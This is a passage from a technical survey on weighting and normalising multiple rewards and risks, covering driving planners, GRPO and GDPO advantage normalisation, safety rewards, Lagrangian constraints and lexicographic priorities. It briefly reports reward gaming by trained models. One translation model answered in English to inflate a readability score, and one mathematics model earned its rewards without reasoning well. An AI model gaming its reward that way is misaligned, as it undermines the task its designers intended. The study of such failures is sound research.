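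The multiplier applies to the whole ethical cost, so it cannot correct an imbalance in scale between mean risk, equality and greatest harm. With weights of 3.33 on each and a gamma of 1, passing the cyclist fast would have an ethical cost of about 3, and the two risk terms together would contribute only 0.0004 of it. A limit on the ethical cost would in effect be a limit on greatest harm. The imbalance is smaller when risks are near 0.1, as they were for most of Li and Okhrin's cyclist scenario, but a system that learned its multiplier there could face a very different balance in ordinary traffic.

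Dangerous situations are also rare in the recorded traffic Li and Okhrin train on, so they make the policy learn more often from stored experiences with high risk. This leaves the weights inside the ethical cost unchanged but gives the policy more practice in situations where expected harm is comparable in size to the worst-case term.

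## Normalising rewards when a policy is learned

A planner picks the option with the best total, so multiplying every total by 10 leaves its choice alone. A system that learns from rewards also responds to their size. Each update changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the rewards, so rewards ten times as large produce steps ten times as long, and long steps can make training unstable. (With rewards, higher is better.)

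With two rewards, an update has the form

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(w_1\,g_1 + w_2\,g_2)$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, η is the learning rate that the engineer sets, and each g is the direction in which the expected value of that reward rises fastest. Multiplying both weights by 10 makes the step longer. Multiplying only one of them also turns the step towards that reward.

The direction matters because a learner can only improve its current policy, using the outputs that policy produces, rather than compare all possible policies. If one reward contributes almost nothing to the early updates, the policy may settle into behaviour that earns the other reward and never learn to earn the first.

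Adam, a widely used optimiser, already rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its updates. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that this seems to remove much of the difference in scale when an agent learns a single value function. But Adam works on the combined update, so it can't restore the influence of a reward that larger ones have outweighed.

Two earlier methods dealt with scale more directly. PopArt, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), normalises the values that a network learns to predict. It learns the scale and shift from the data and, when they change, keeps the network's predictions in the original units the same. MO-MPO, from *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), replaces weights with a setting for each objective that limits how much it can influence the policy, so preferences no longer depend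 on the units of the rewards. Finding a range of trade-offs this way requires many training runs with different settings.

### How GRPO uses rewards

Engineers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One update works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically between 4 and 16. These form a group.
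2. The software scores each answer on every reward and adds up the weighted scores to get a total R.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing the probabilities.

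For answer j, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

This is standardisation with the group as the reference set. The group's mean replaces the separate network that older methods train to predict the average reward.

GRPO divides the total reward by a single number, which leaves the exchange rates between rewards as the designer set them but changes how much each prompt counts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it introduces statistical bias. It can also change the policy that training ends with. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, and calculates that dividing by the standard deviation shifts the final probability of the best answer by up to 0.19.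 Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

GRPO does not correct for differences in spread between the rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In their example, two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

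### Normalising each reward first

Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding them up. If r₁ to r_n are the rewards, then

$$A_j = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,j} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{sd}(r_1)} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{r_{n,j} - \text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{sd}(r_n)}$$

Their own version has no weights. With K uncorrelated rewards, each one's correlation with the advantage is then 1/√K, whatever its original spread.

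*GDPO*, published by Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia in January 2026, uses the same normalisation with weights, then standardises the summed rewards over the whole batch of prompts. This step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it does not affect the exchange rates. It keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different scaling for this step, based on the correlations between rewards, but claims only that the scaling is compatible with GDPO, not that it always improves on it.

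Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference from GRPO with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, each 0.5 from the mean. The standard deviation, calculated by dividing by one less than the number of answers, is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, each total is 1 from the mean and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. With two answers, GRPO's advantages therefore depend only on which total is higher.

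| Second answer earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Under GDPO, each reward that differs between the answers contributes 0.71, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. Liu and colleagues argue that satisfying two rewards should produce a stronger signal than satisfying only one.

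Leaving out GRPO's division would also separate these two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 in one and ±1 in the other. Liu and colleagues reply that with more answers or more rewards, this fix produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO does. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that summing the rewards first always gives equal advantages to answers with equal totals, whereas normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages.

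It is not obvious that telling them apart is an improvement. Suppose four answers earn these rewards, with equal weights:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO ranks answer 1 above answers 2 and 3 because fewer answers earned reward 1. If the designer chose equal weights because the two rewards matter equally, the first three answers are equally good, and GRPO correctly treats them alike. GDPO makes additional distinctions because it changes the effective relative weights of the rewards.

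Liu and colleagues also give a case with three answers, in which the first two earn only reward 1 and the third earns only reward 2. They write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages. That is true for each reward separately, but the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for reward 1 and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for reward 2, so with equal weights each answer's sum is zero, as under GRPO.

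### Rewards on different scales

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model has to call the right software functions with the right inputs. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four answers per question. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the answer, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the calls with the right ones. These are averages over five runs on a public benchmark:

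| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so GDPO changed the exchange rate between the two rewards as well as the number of distinct advantages. The comparison with GRPO can't show which change helped. Running GRPO with correctness rescaled to the same range as format would separate the two effects.

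The 0% is surprising because removing the standard deviation changes only how much the prompts count relative to each other, not the exchange rate within a prompt. Suppose four answers to one prompt are equally correct, but only half have the right format. On a second prompt, all four have the right format, but half score 3 for correctness and half score −3. The advantages are ±0.5 on the first prompt and ±3 on the second without the division, and ±0.87 on both with it. In this example, GRPO's division makes the prompt where only format varies count six times as much, relative to the other prompt, as it would without the division. Losing this boost may be why the model never learned the format. *SAW* (2026) reports a related pattern on the same task under ordinary GRPO, where correctness levelled off quickly while format kept changing, and proposes changing the weights during training.

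Ichihara and colleagues found a more striking failure when training a model to translate English into Japanese. They rewarded a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for accuracy and for readability, measured by a score that favours easy Japanese words. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. Normalising each reward separately raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model judged these translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO translations.

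In another of their tests, the learner chooses between 50 slot machines and receives three rewards with very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. But the same machine has the highest average for all three rewards, so the test contains no real trade-off. Dividing by the standard deviation helps here because it shrinks the noisiest reward. But a reward can also vary widely because a lot is at stake, as with the cyclist's risk on the blind bend, and then shrinking it does harm.

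In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) independently tested GDPO's normalisation. They trained models on mathematics without the correct answers, using two rewards: how many of the model's other answers agree with this one, and how confident the model is in its words. When they combined the rewards before normalising, confidence contributed about ten times as much to the updates as agreement, and accuracy suffered. Normalising the rewards separately corrected this, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 steps, because it could earn the rewards without reasoning well. Keeping it at about 89% of its best accuracy at step 340 required an additional penalty on the small share of words responsible for most of the loss of variety.

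GDPO had less success in practitioners' training runs, according to the logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026). None of the four variants beat the existing method. The first used five rewards, and *What Broke & Why* attributes its failure to dilution of the correctness signal. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, if the five rewards were uncorrelated and equally weighted, each of them, including correctness, would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the advantage. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO, because one variant ran out of memory and the diagnoses are only a few words long. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving the other rewards only to correct answers.

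### Rewards of different difficulty

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The two rewards had the same scale, but a model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can learn mathematics. Under both GDPO and GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO. On AIME, an American school competition, the model's final accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, but it had scored 29.8% before this training.

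The obvious remedy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the experiment with a conditioned reward, which an answer earns only if it is both short enough and correct. Each cell gives the accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the length limit:

| Weight on length | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
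|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers. With the plain reward, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and more than 95% of answers still stayed within the limit.

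Part of the explanation under GRPO is that the weight can cancel. On a hard question, every answer may be wrong, so the totals differ only in the length reward s, multiplied by its weight w:

$$A_j = \frac{w\,s_j - w\,\text{mean}(s)}{w\,\text{sd}(s)} = \frac{s_j - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{sd}(s)}$$

On such a question, a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this and tests it on language-model agents that received a small extra reward for their predictions. Changing the weight on this reward tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight.

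GDPO applies the weight after normalisation, so the weight doesn't cancel within a prompt. But when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, correctness contributes nothing, so even a small weight on length pushes the model towards shorter answers.

The conditioned reward removes this push, as the totals with equal weights show:

| Answer | Plain length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
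| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With the plain reward, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Lowering the weight on length breaks this tie, but a short wrong answer still scores higher than a long wrong one. This holds for any positive weight on length, so reweighting cannot reproduce the effect of conditioning the length reward on correctness.

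It raised accuracy on AIME at the original weights, from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, but more answers exceeded the length limit. Changing the weight on length also had more effect, though the effect was less smooth than Liu and colleagues suggest. With GDPO, almost all of the change in how many answers exceeded the limit came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

The 4.4-point gap between the two methods is little more than one of the 30 questions in that year's AIME, and it shrinks to 0.9 points at a weight of 0.25. The averages over all five mathematics benchmarks are better evidence for GDPO. With the conditioned reward at full weight, GDPO was 70.4% accurate, with 4.9% of answers over the limit. GRPO reached the same accuracy at a weight of 0.5, but with 17.1% of answers over the limit, and it did not match GDPO on both measures at any of its four weights.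 The benefit therefore does not seem to come only from the choice of weight.

GDPO did not outperform GRPO on every benchmark, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. With the plain reward at full weight, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate under GRPO on two of the five benchmarks. On programming tasks with three rewards, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and shorter answers.

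### The exchange rate on each prompt

Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers in a group earn it. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so normalising it multiplies the difference between success and failure by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}}$$

(Dividing by one less than the number of answers, as in the two-answer example, makes the multiplier about 3% smaller with 16 answers.)

| Successes out of 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
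|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | none | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | none |

When all the answers succeed or all fail, the reward contributes nothing. Otherwise, the exchange rate between two rewards a and b on a prompt is

$$\frac{w_a}{w_b} \times \frac{\sqrt{p_b\,(1-p_b)}}{\sqrt{p_a\,(1-p_a)}}$$

With equal weights, if 8 of the 16 answers to a prompt are correct and 15 have the right format, a format error counts about 2.1 times as much as a wrong answer. On a harder prompt, where one answer is correct and 8 have the right format, correctness counts about 2.1 times as much as format. The effective relative weight of correctness and format differs by a factor of more than 4 between the two prompts, although the designer has not changed the weights. The same thing happens between scenes in a planner that normalises each scene separately.

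The multiplier also changes the objective that training maximises. With a large group, the average update on a prompt is the gradient of the success rate p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This equals the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), which rises fastest when p is near 0 or 1. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds 0.64 to this objective, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20. A designer who wants the highest average success rate would value the two improvements equally.

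Some critics object that GDPO does not solve the basic problem of weighting. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls GDPO a form of implicit reward weighting and argues that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. The exchange-rate formula supports the first claim, and the second applies to any method that adds the rewards into one update.

### A safety reward that answers rarely fail

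*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. Safety rewards also tend to have a very high success rate, because most answers are safe.

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, and 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe. About 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no unsafe answer, so the safety reward has no effect in those groups. The same is true under GRPO, because both methods subtract the group's mean.

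In most of the remaining groups, exactly one answer is unsafe. Its normalised safety reward is −3.87, and each of the others gets 0.26. If half the answers are correct, the normalised correctness reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With equal weights, an unsafe correct answer therefore scores −2.87 and a safe wrong answer scores −0.74. GDPO is more cautious than GRPO on this prompt, because GRPO gives both answers a total reward of 1 and the same advantage.

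If a prompt instead leads the model to give 8 unsafe answers out of 16, again with half of the answers correct, each unsafe answer gets −1 for safety, the same as a wrong answer gets for correctness. An unsafe correct answer therefore ties with a safe wrong one. GDPO gives each violation the least weight on prompts where violations are about as common as safe answers.

The normalised reward also depends on the size of the group. A single unsafe answer among G gets −√(G − 1), which is −1.73 with 4 answers, −3.87 with 16 and −7.94 with 64. An engineer who samples more answers to make training steadier would also raise the penalty for a rare violation.

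The size of the penalty for an unsafe answer does not affect the normalised rewards. If the designer scores an unsafe answer −100 instead of 0, the difference between safe and unsafe scores grows, but the standard deviation it is divided by grows by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues prove that no such rescaling affects their method, and present this as an advantage because designers don't need to tune the scales. This is useful when a reward comes from a neural network whose scale nobody chose. But if the designer chose −100 deliberately, normalisation removes the effect of that choice, and only a weight applied afterwards can restore it.

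A large multiplier also magnifies mistakes. If a safety classifier wrongly flags one of 16 safe answers, that answer gets a normalised safety reward of −3.87. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that under GRPO, a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward, other things being equal. The same reasoning applies to a reward normalised on its own. The variance of the safety reward is about 4.3 times lower with one unsafe answer in 16 than with eight, so the bound is about 4.3 times higher.

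*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that GRPO can also amplify noise. When two rewards pull in opposite directions, they can nearly cancel in the total, so GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation. Normalising each reward separately avoids this. When a single reward hardly varies, separate normalisation relies on a small constant added to the standard deviation. But *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives the usual constant as 0.000001, which is far too small to limit the amplification of a reward with a standard deviation of 0.01.

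### Statistics that do not change from prompt to prompt

A designer can keep the exchange rate the same across prompts by calculating each reward's standard deviation over the whole batch instead of within each group. The rate would still drift during training, because the spread of each reward changes as the model improves.

Fixed statistics prevent this drift. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used about 5% of the training data to measure the standard deviations of two rewards, one for covering the right topics and one for keeping to the target length. They set each weight to 1 divided by that reward's standard deviation, doubled the topic weight because topics mattered more to them, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. GRPO then used the weighted total. On every prompt, one sample standard deviation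 of the topic reward therefore counts twice as much as one sample standard deviation of the length reward.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines many more rewards to train a model that answers medical questions. Its method, Reference-Frozen Normalization, uses fixed statistics to put each reward on a stable scale. The weights then vary with task difficulty, safety risk and the overlap between rewards, so the exchange rates still change during training, but they follow rules the designer has written. Under GDPO, the rates depend on the answers the model happens to produce.

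Statistics taken from the starting model can be unreliable when an event is rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of containing no unsafe answers, which would make the standard deviation zero. The designer would need a much larger sample, or prompts chosen to provoke unsafe answers.

A different problem arises when one policy has to serve many preferences. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a robot controller that takes as input the user's weights for objectives such as speed and energy use. The controller also receives target scores, which they set to the maximum of 1 on every objective. They normalise each score using runs with similar preferences, so a 1 means roughly the best that those runs achieved. If it meant the best score in all the data, the targets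 would require top speed and minimal energy use together, which no robot can deliver. Under their normalisation, however, a speed score of 1 stands for a different speed under each preference, so the normalised scores can't be compared between preferences.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, deliberately keep the designer's ratios. They calculate a separate advantage for each reward, subtract its mean over the batch, and divide all of them by the standard deviation of their sum:

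$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{A_k - \text{mean}(A_k)}{\text{sd}(A_1 + \dots + A_K)}$$

Two uncorrelated advantages with standard deviations of 5 and 1 end up with standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.20, still in a ratio of 5 to 1. Munn and colleagues reject standardising each advantage separately because that would make the two equal and erase the relative scale of the rewards. Their full method improved on the standard algorithm by an average of 4.6% over 13 simulated robot tasks, but it also resolves conflicts between rewards, so the result does not show how much the normalisation contributed.

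The choice of statistics greatly affects how much a rare safety violation counts. This table shows how many wrong answers one unsafe answer counts for. It assumes that the weights are equal, that half the answers are correct, and that 1 answer in 100 is unsafe across the batch, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the starting model.

| Standard deviations from | Prompt with 1 of 16 unsafe | Prompt with 8 of 16 unsafe |
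|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own answers (GDPO) | 2.1 | 1 |
| The whole batch | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The starting model | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| The combined total (one common scale) | 1 | 1 |

The common scale is the only one of the four that reproduces the designer's ratio of 1 to 1 on both prompts. It is the natural choice when someone has worked out how heavily to penalise a violation, because a penalty of 100 then counts a hundred times as much as a wrong answer. But it also preserves ratios that nobody chose. In the translation experiment, readability would have dominated the reward under a common scale, and the model could still have learned to answer in English.

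## Limits and priority orders in place of weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one component can make up for a loss on any other, including safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) presents a method for training robots that was built partly to avoid this. The paper argues that a fixed penalty enforces no safety boundary, so training can still favour a high-reward trajectory that exceeds the safety budget. A designer who agrees can set a safety limit or rank safety ahead of everything else.

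### A limit on risk

In the constrained form, the planner minimises delay d subject to a limit L on mean risk r:

$$\min_x\; d(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x) \le L$$

The car behind the cyclist can wait (A), pass slowly (B) or pass fast (C). The delays are 12, 4 and 0 seconds, and the mean risks are 0.3, 2 and 6, in units of 0.00001. A risk limit of 3 excludes C, and the car passes slowly because B is quicker than A. A limit of 1 leaves only A. The planner never adds delay to risk, so it needs no normaliser.

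With a limit, the planner can also choose options that no weights would select. For example, if the late pass B2, with a delay of 8 seconds and a mean risk of 4, replaces B, a risk limit of 5 excludes C and the planner chooses B2. Irrelevant options also don't affect the choice. Pulling out in front of an oncoming vehicle (D) has a risk of 100, so the limit excludes it and the planner chooses as before.

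The limit also works on different roads, provided the planner has a fallback. On the quiet road, where the risks are a hundred times lower, a limit of 3 allows every option and the car passes fast. On the blind bend, even waiting has a risk of 30, so no option meets the limit. If the planner then falls back on the least risky option, the car waits. A fixed exchange rate of 210,500 seconds per unit of risk leads to the same choices.

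However, a limit on *mean* risk still involves dividing by the number of people. Eight pedestrians on the pavement, none of them in danger, lower the mean risk of passing fast from 6 to 1.2, so a limit of 3 allows it. A limit on each person's risk avoids this, because the cyclist's risk stays at 9 however many people are nearby.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

A limit on risk still implies an exchange rate between risk and delay, even though the formula no longer contains one. Up to the limit, extra risk doesn't count against an option. With a limit of 3, the car chooses a pass with a delay of 3.9 seconds and a risk of 3 over B, so it accepts 50% more risk to save a tenth of a second. Above the limit, no saving in time can justify the risk. The car rejects a pass with no delay and a risk of 3.01, even if the only alternative is a very long wait. Few people value safety in quite this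 way, although a limit makes sense where a law sets one.

Someone also has to choose the limit. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), from the Technical University of Munich, bases it on comparisons with other kinds of transport and on risk-benefit analysis, which is established for approving medicines. The choice is still a trade-off between safety and mobility, made in advance for every scene.

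The Lagrange multiplier is the exchange rate that a limit implies in a particular scene. Suppose the car can choose any delay from 0 to 12 seconds, and its mean risk, in units of 0.00001, is

$$r(d) = 0.3 + 5.7\left(1 - \frac{d}{12}\right)^2$$

The Lagrangian adds the amount by which risk exceeds the limit, times a multiplier λ, to the delay. Setting its derivative to zero gives the multiplier:

$$d + \lambda\,(r(d) - L) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = -\frac{1}{r'(d)} = \frac{1}{0.95\,(1 - d/12)}$$

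The multiplier is the delay saved per unit of extra risk when the designer relaxes the limit slightly. It is zero if the limit makes no difference, as on the quiet road. A limit of 3 leads to a delay of 3.7 seconds and a multiplier of 1.53 seconds per 0.00001 of risk, or about 153,000 seconds per unit of risk. A limit of 1 leads to a delay of 7.8 seconds and a multiplier of about 300,000 seconds per unit of risk.

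In this scene, a weighted sum with a rate of 153,000 gives the same delay as a limit of 3, but the two methods give different delays when the scene changes. If every risk doubles, the weighted sum keeps its rate and gives a delay of 7.9 seconds, which lowers the risk to about 1.95. The limit still allows a risk of 3, so it gives a delay of 6.5 seconds, and the implied rate falls to about 115,000. The car is therefore less cautious on the more dangerous road under the limit than under the weighted sum.

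No multiplier makes B2 minimise the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian is a weighted sum plus a constant, so minimising it cannot select an unsupported option such as B2.

### Multipliers that change during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit usually applies to a policy's average cost. This makes B2 less attractive, because a policy can meet the limit by choosing at random between other options. With a limit of 5 on average risk, the car can pass fast in about 82% of encounters and wait in the rest, for an average delay of 2.1 seconds, compared with 8 for B2. This does not protect each cyclist, because the risk in a fast pass is still above 5. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form have the same best value (strong duality) under a regularity condition,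 roughly that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

Training usually adjusts the multiplier step by step. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the standard rule as

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_C - L)\}$$

where J_C is the policy's cost and K sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit, by which time it may be too high. The cost can therefore swing back and forth across the limit during training. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. In tests with simulated robots, these terms reduced the swings.

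Scale still matters because the multiplier is an exchange rate between reward and cost. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but needs a multiplier ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues point out that K must also be ten times as large for training to proceed the same way. Rescaling the cost and its limit, as in the example of Li and Okhrin's ethical cost, has a stronger effect. If both grow tenfold, K has to fall to a hundredth of its value.

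Multiplying the rewards for the same task by 0.1, 1 and 10 produced very different training runs. Rescaling the cost's part of each update to the same length as the reward's part, before applying the multiplier, made the three runs nearly identical. This normaliser depends on the current policy, so it changes throughout training. That is acceptable here because the designer chose the limit, and the multiplier can adjust to any positive scale. It would be a serious fault if the designer had chosen the multiplier.

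Two papers build on this work. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that the added terms need retuning in each environment, and proposes an update rule that adapts to the training run. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add limits to GRPO. Like GDPO, their method standardises the reward and each cost within the group before weighting them by the multipliers. They argue that under ordinary GRPO, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weights of the other terms. But ordinary GRPO divides the total by a single number, which cannot change those relative weights within a group.

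They tested the method on a driving model with 3 billion parameters. The limits required 99% of trajectories to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay on the drivable area and 99% to keep to the right direction. These are results on difficult recorded scenes, with each reward standardised separately in all three kinds of training:

| Training | No at-fault collision | On the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
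|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| Weights chosen from the model's earlier driving | 93.2% | 76.5% | 89.0% | 62.3% |
| Limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% | 77.4% |

With equal weights, the model made more progress by driving less safely. The limits reversed this, but the model still missed the 99% target on all three limits. A learned limit is therefore a target that the model may miss, and Girgis and colleagues call these constraints soft. They also tried only two sets of fixed weights, so other weights might have come closer.

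### Strict priority and tolerances

A lexicographic order ranks the components and compares options on the most important one first. It uses the next component only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match. With risk ranked first, the car behind the cyclist waits, and it would wait ten minutes even to lower the mean risk from 0.3 to 0.299.

Strict priority therefore implies an unlimited exchange rate. In this scene, any rate above 470,600 seconds per unit of risk gives the same choice as strict priority, but no finite rate does so in every scene. Even at a billion seconds per unit, the car would accept an extra risk of 0.00000001 to save 12 seconds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent someone's preferences and an ordered list of rewards is needed instead. It also proves that, with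 such a list, a single fixed policy can be best from every starting point, which constrained problems don't always allow.

Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so under strict priority delay would hardly ever matter. Practical versions therefore treat small differences as ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a procedure with these steps:

1. Find the best value on the most important component.
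2. Keep every option within a tolerance of that value.
3. Repeat with the next component, using only the options that remain.
4. On the last component, keep only the best.

With a tolerance of 1.8 on mean risk, the cutoff is 2.1, so A and B remain and the car passes slowly. With a tolerance of 1, the car waits. The tolerance has the same units as risk, and choosing it means deciding whether saving 8 seconds justifies an extra risk of 1.7. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls the need to set this tolerance the main disadvantage of the lexicographic approach. *LPPG-RL* (2025) describes a similar problem with earlier learning methods, whose designers had to repeatedly tune thresholds to fit the scale of each reward.

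A percentage tolerance has no units, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a scene is. If the limit is seven times the lowest available risk, the car passes slowly on the quiet road, the ordinary road and the blind bend, because the ratios between the risks are the same on all three. Normalising each scene separately has the same fault.

Tolerances can also bring back rank reversal. Suppose the tolerance is 1.8 and the car is given another option, stopping well back for 40 seconds at no risk. The lowest available risk is now 0, so the cutoff falls from 2.1 to 1.8, and the car waits instead of passing slowly, even though it doesn't choose the new option. A fixed limit would not change when an option is added.

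Comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle. With a tolerance of 4.5, B ties with A on risk and beats it on delay, and C ties with B on risk and beats it on delay. But A beats C on risk, because their risks differ by 5.7, which is more than the tolerance. The step-by-step procedure avoids cycles within a single list because it compares every option with the same cutoff.

### Maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner

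Geisslinger's Munich planner combines a limit with weights. It first discards every trajectory whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, then picks the best of the rest by the usual weighted sum of risk, mobility and comfort. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses among all of them using the same sum without mobility and comfort.

He demonstrates the effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because following the scooter would keep it far below its target speed. With a limit of 0.0000001 and the same weights, it stays behind, even though the planner has no rule about scooters or overtaking. This requires a long enough planning horizon. With a horizon of 1 second instead of 2, the planner cannot properly assess the risk of overtaking and may start a dangerous manoeuvre.

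Geisslinger then tried several limits in the 2,000 simulated scenarios. The harm figures are for the planner with the survey weights, and the average risks are in units of 0.00001:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm | Average risk, survey weights | Average risk, no risk term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.21 | 3.83 | 10.8 |
| 0.001 | 14.13 | 3.38 | 8.29 |
| 0.0001 | 13.32 | 2.62 | 7.13 |
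| 0.00001 | 12.00 | 2.46 | 7.25 |
| 0.000001 | 12.73 | 2.48 | 8.63 |

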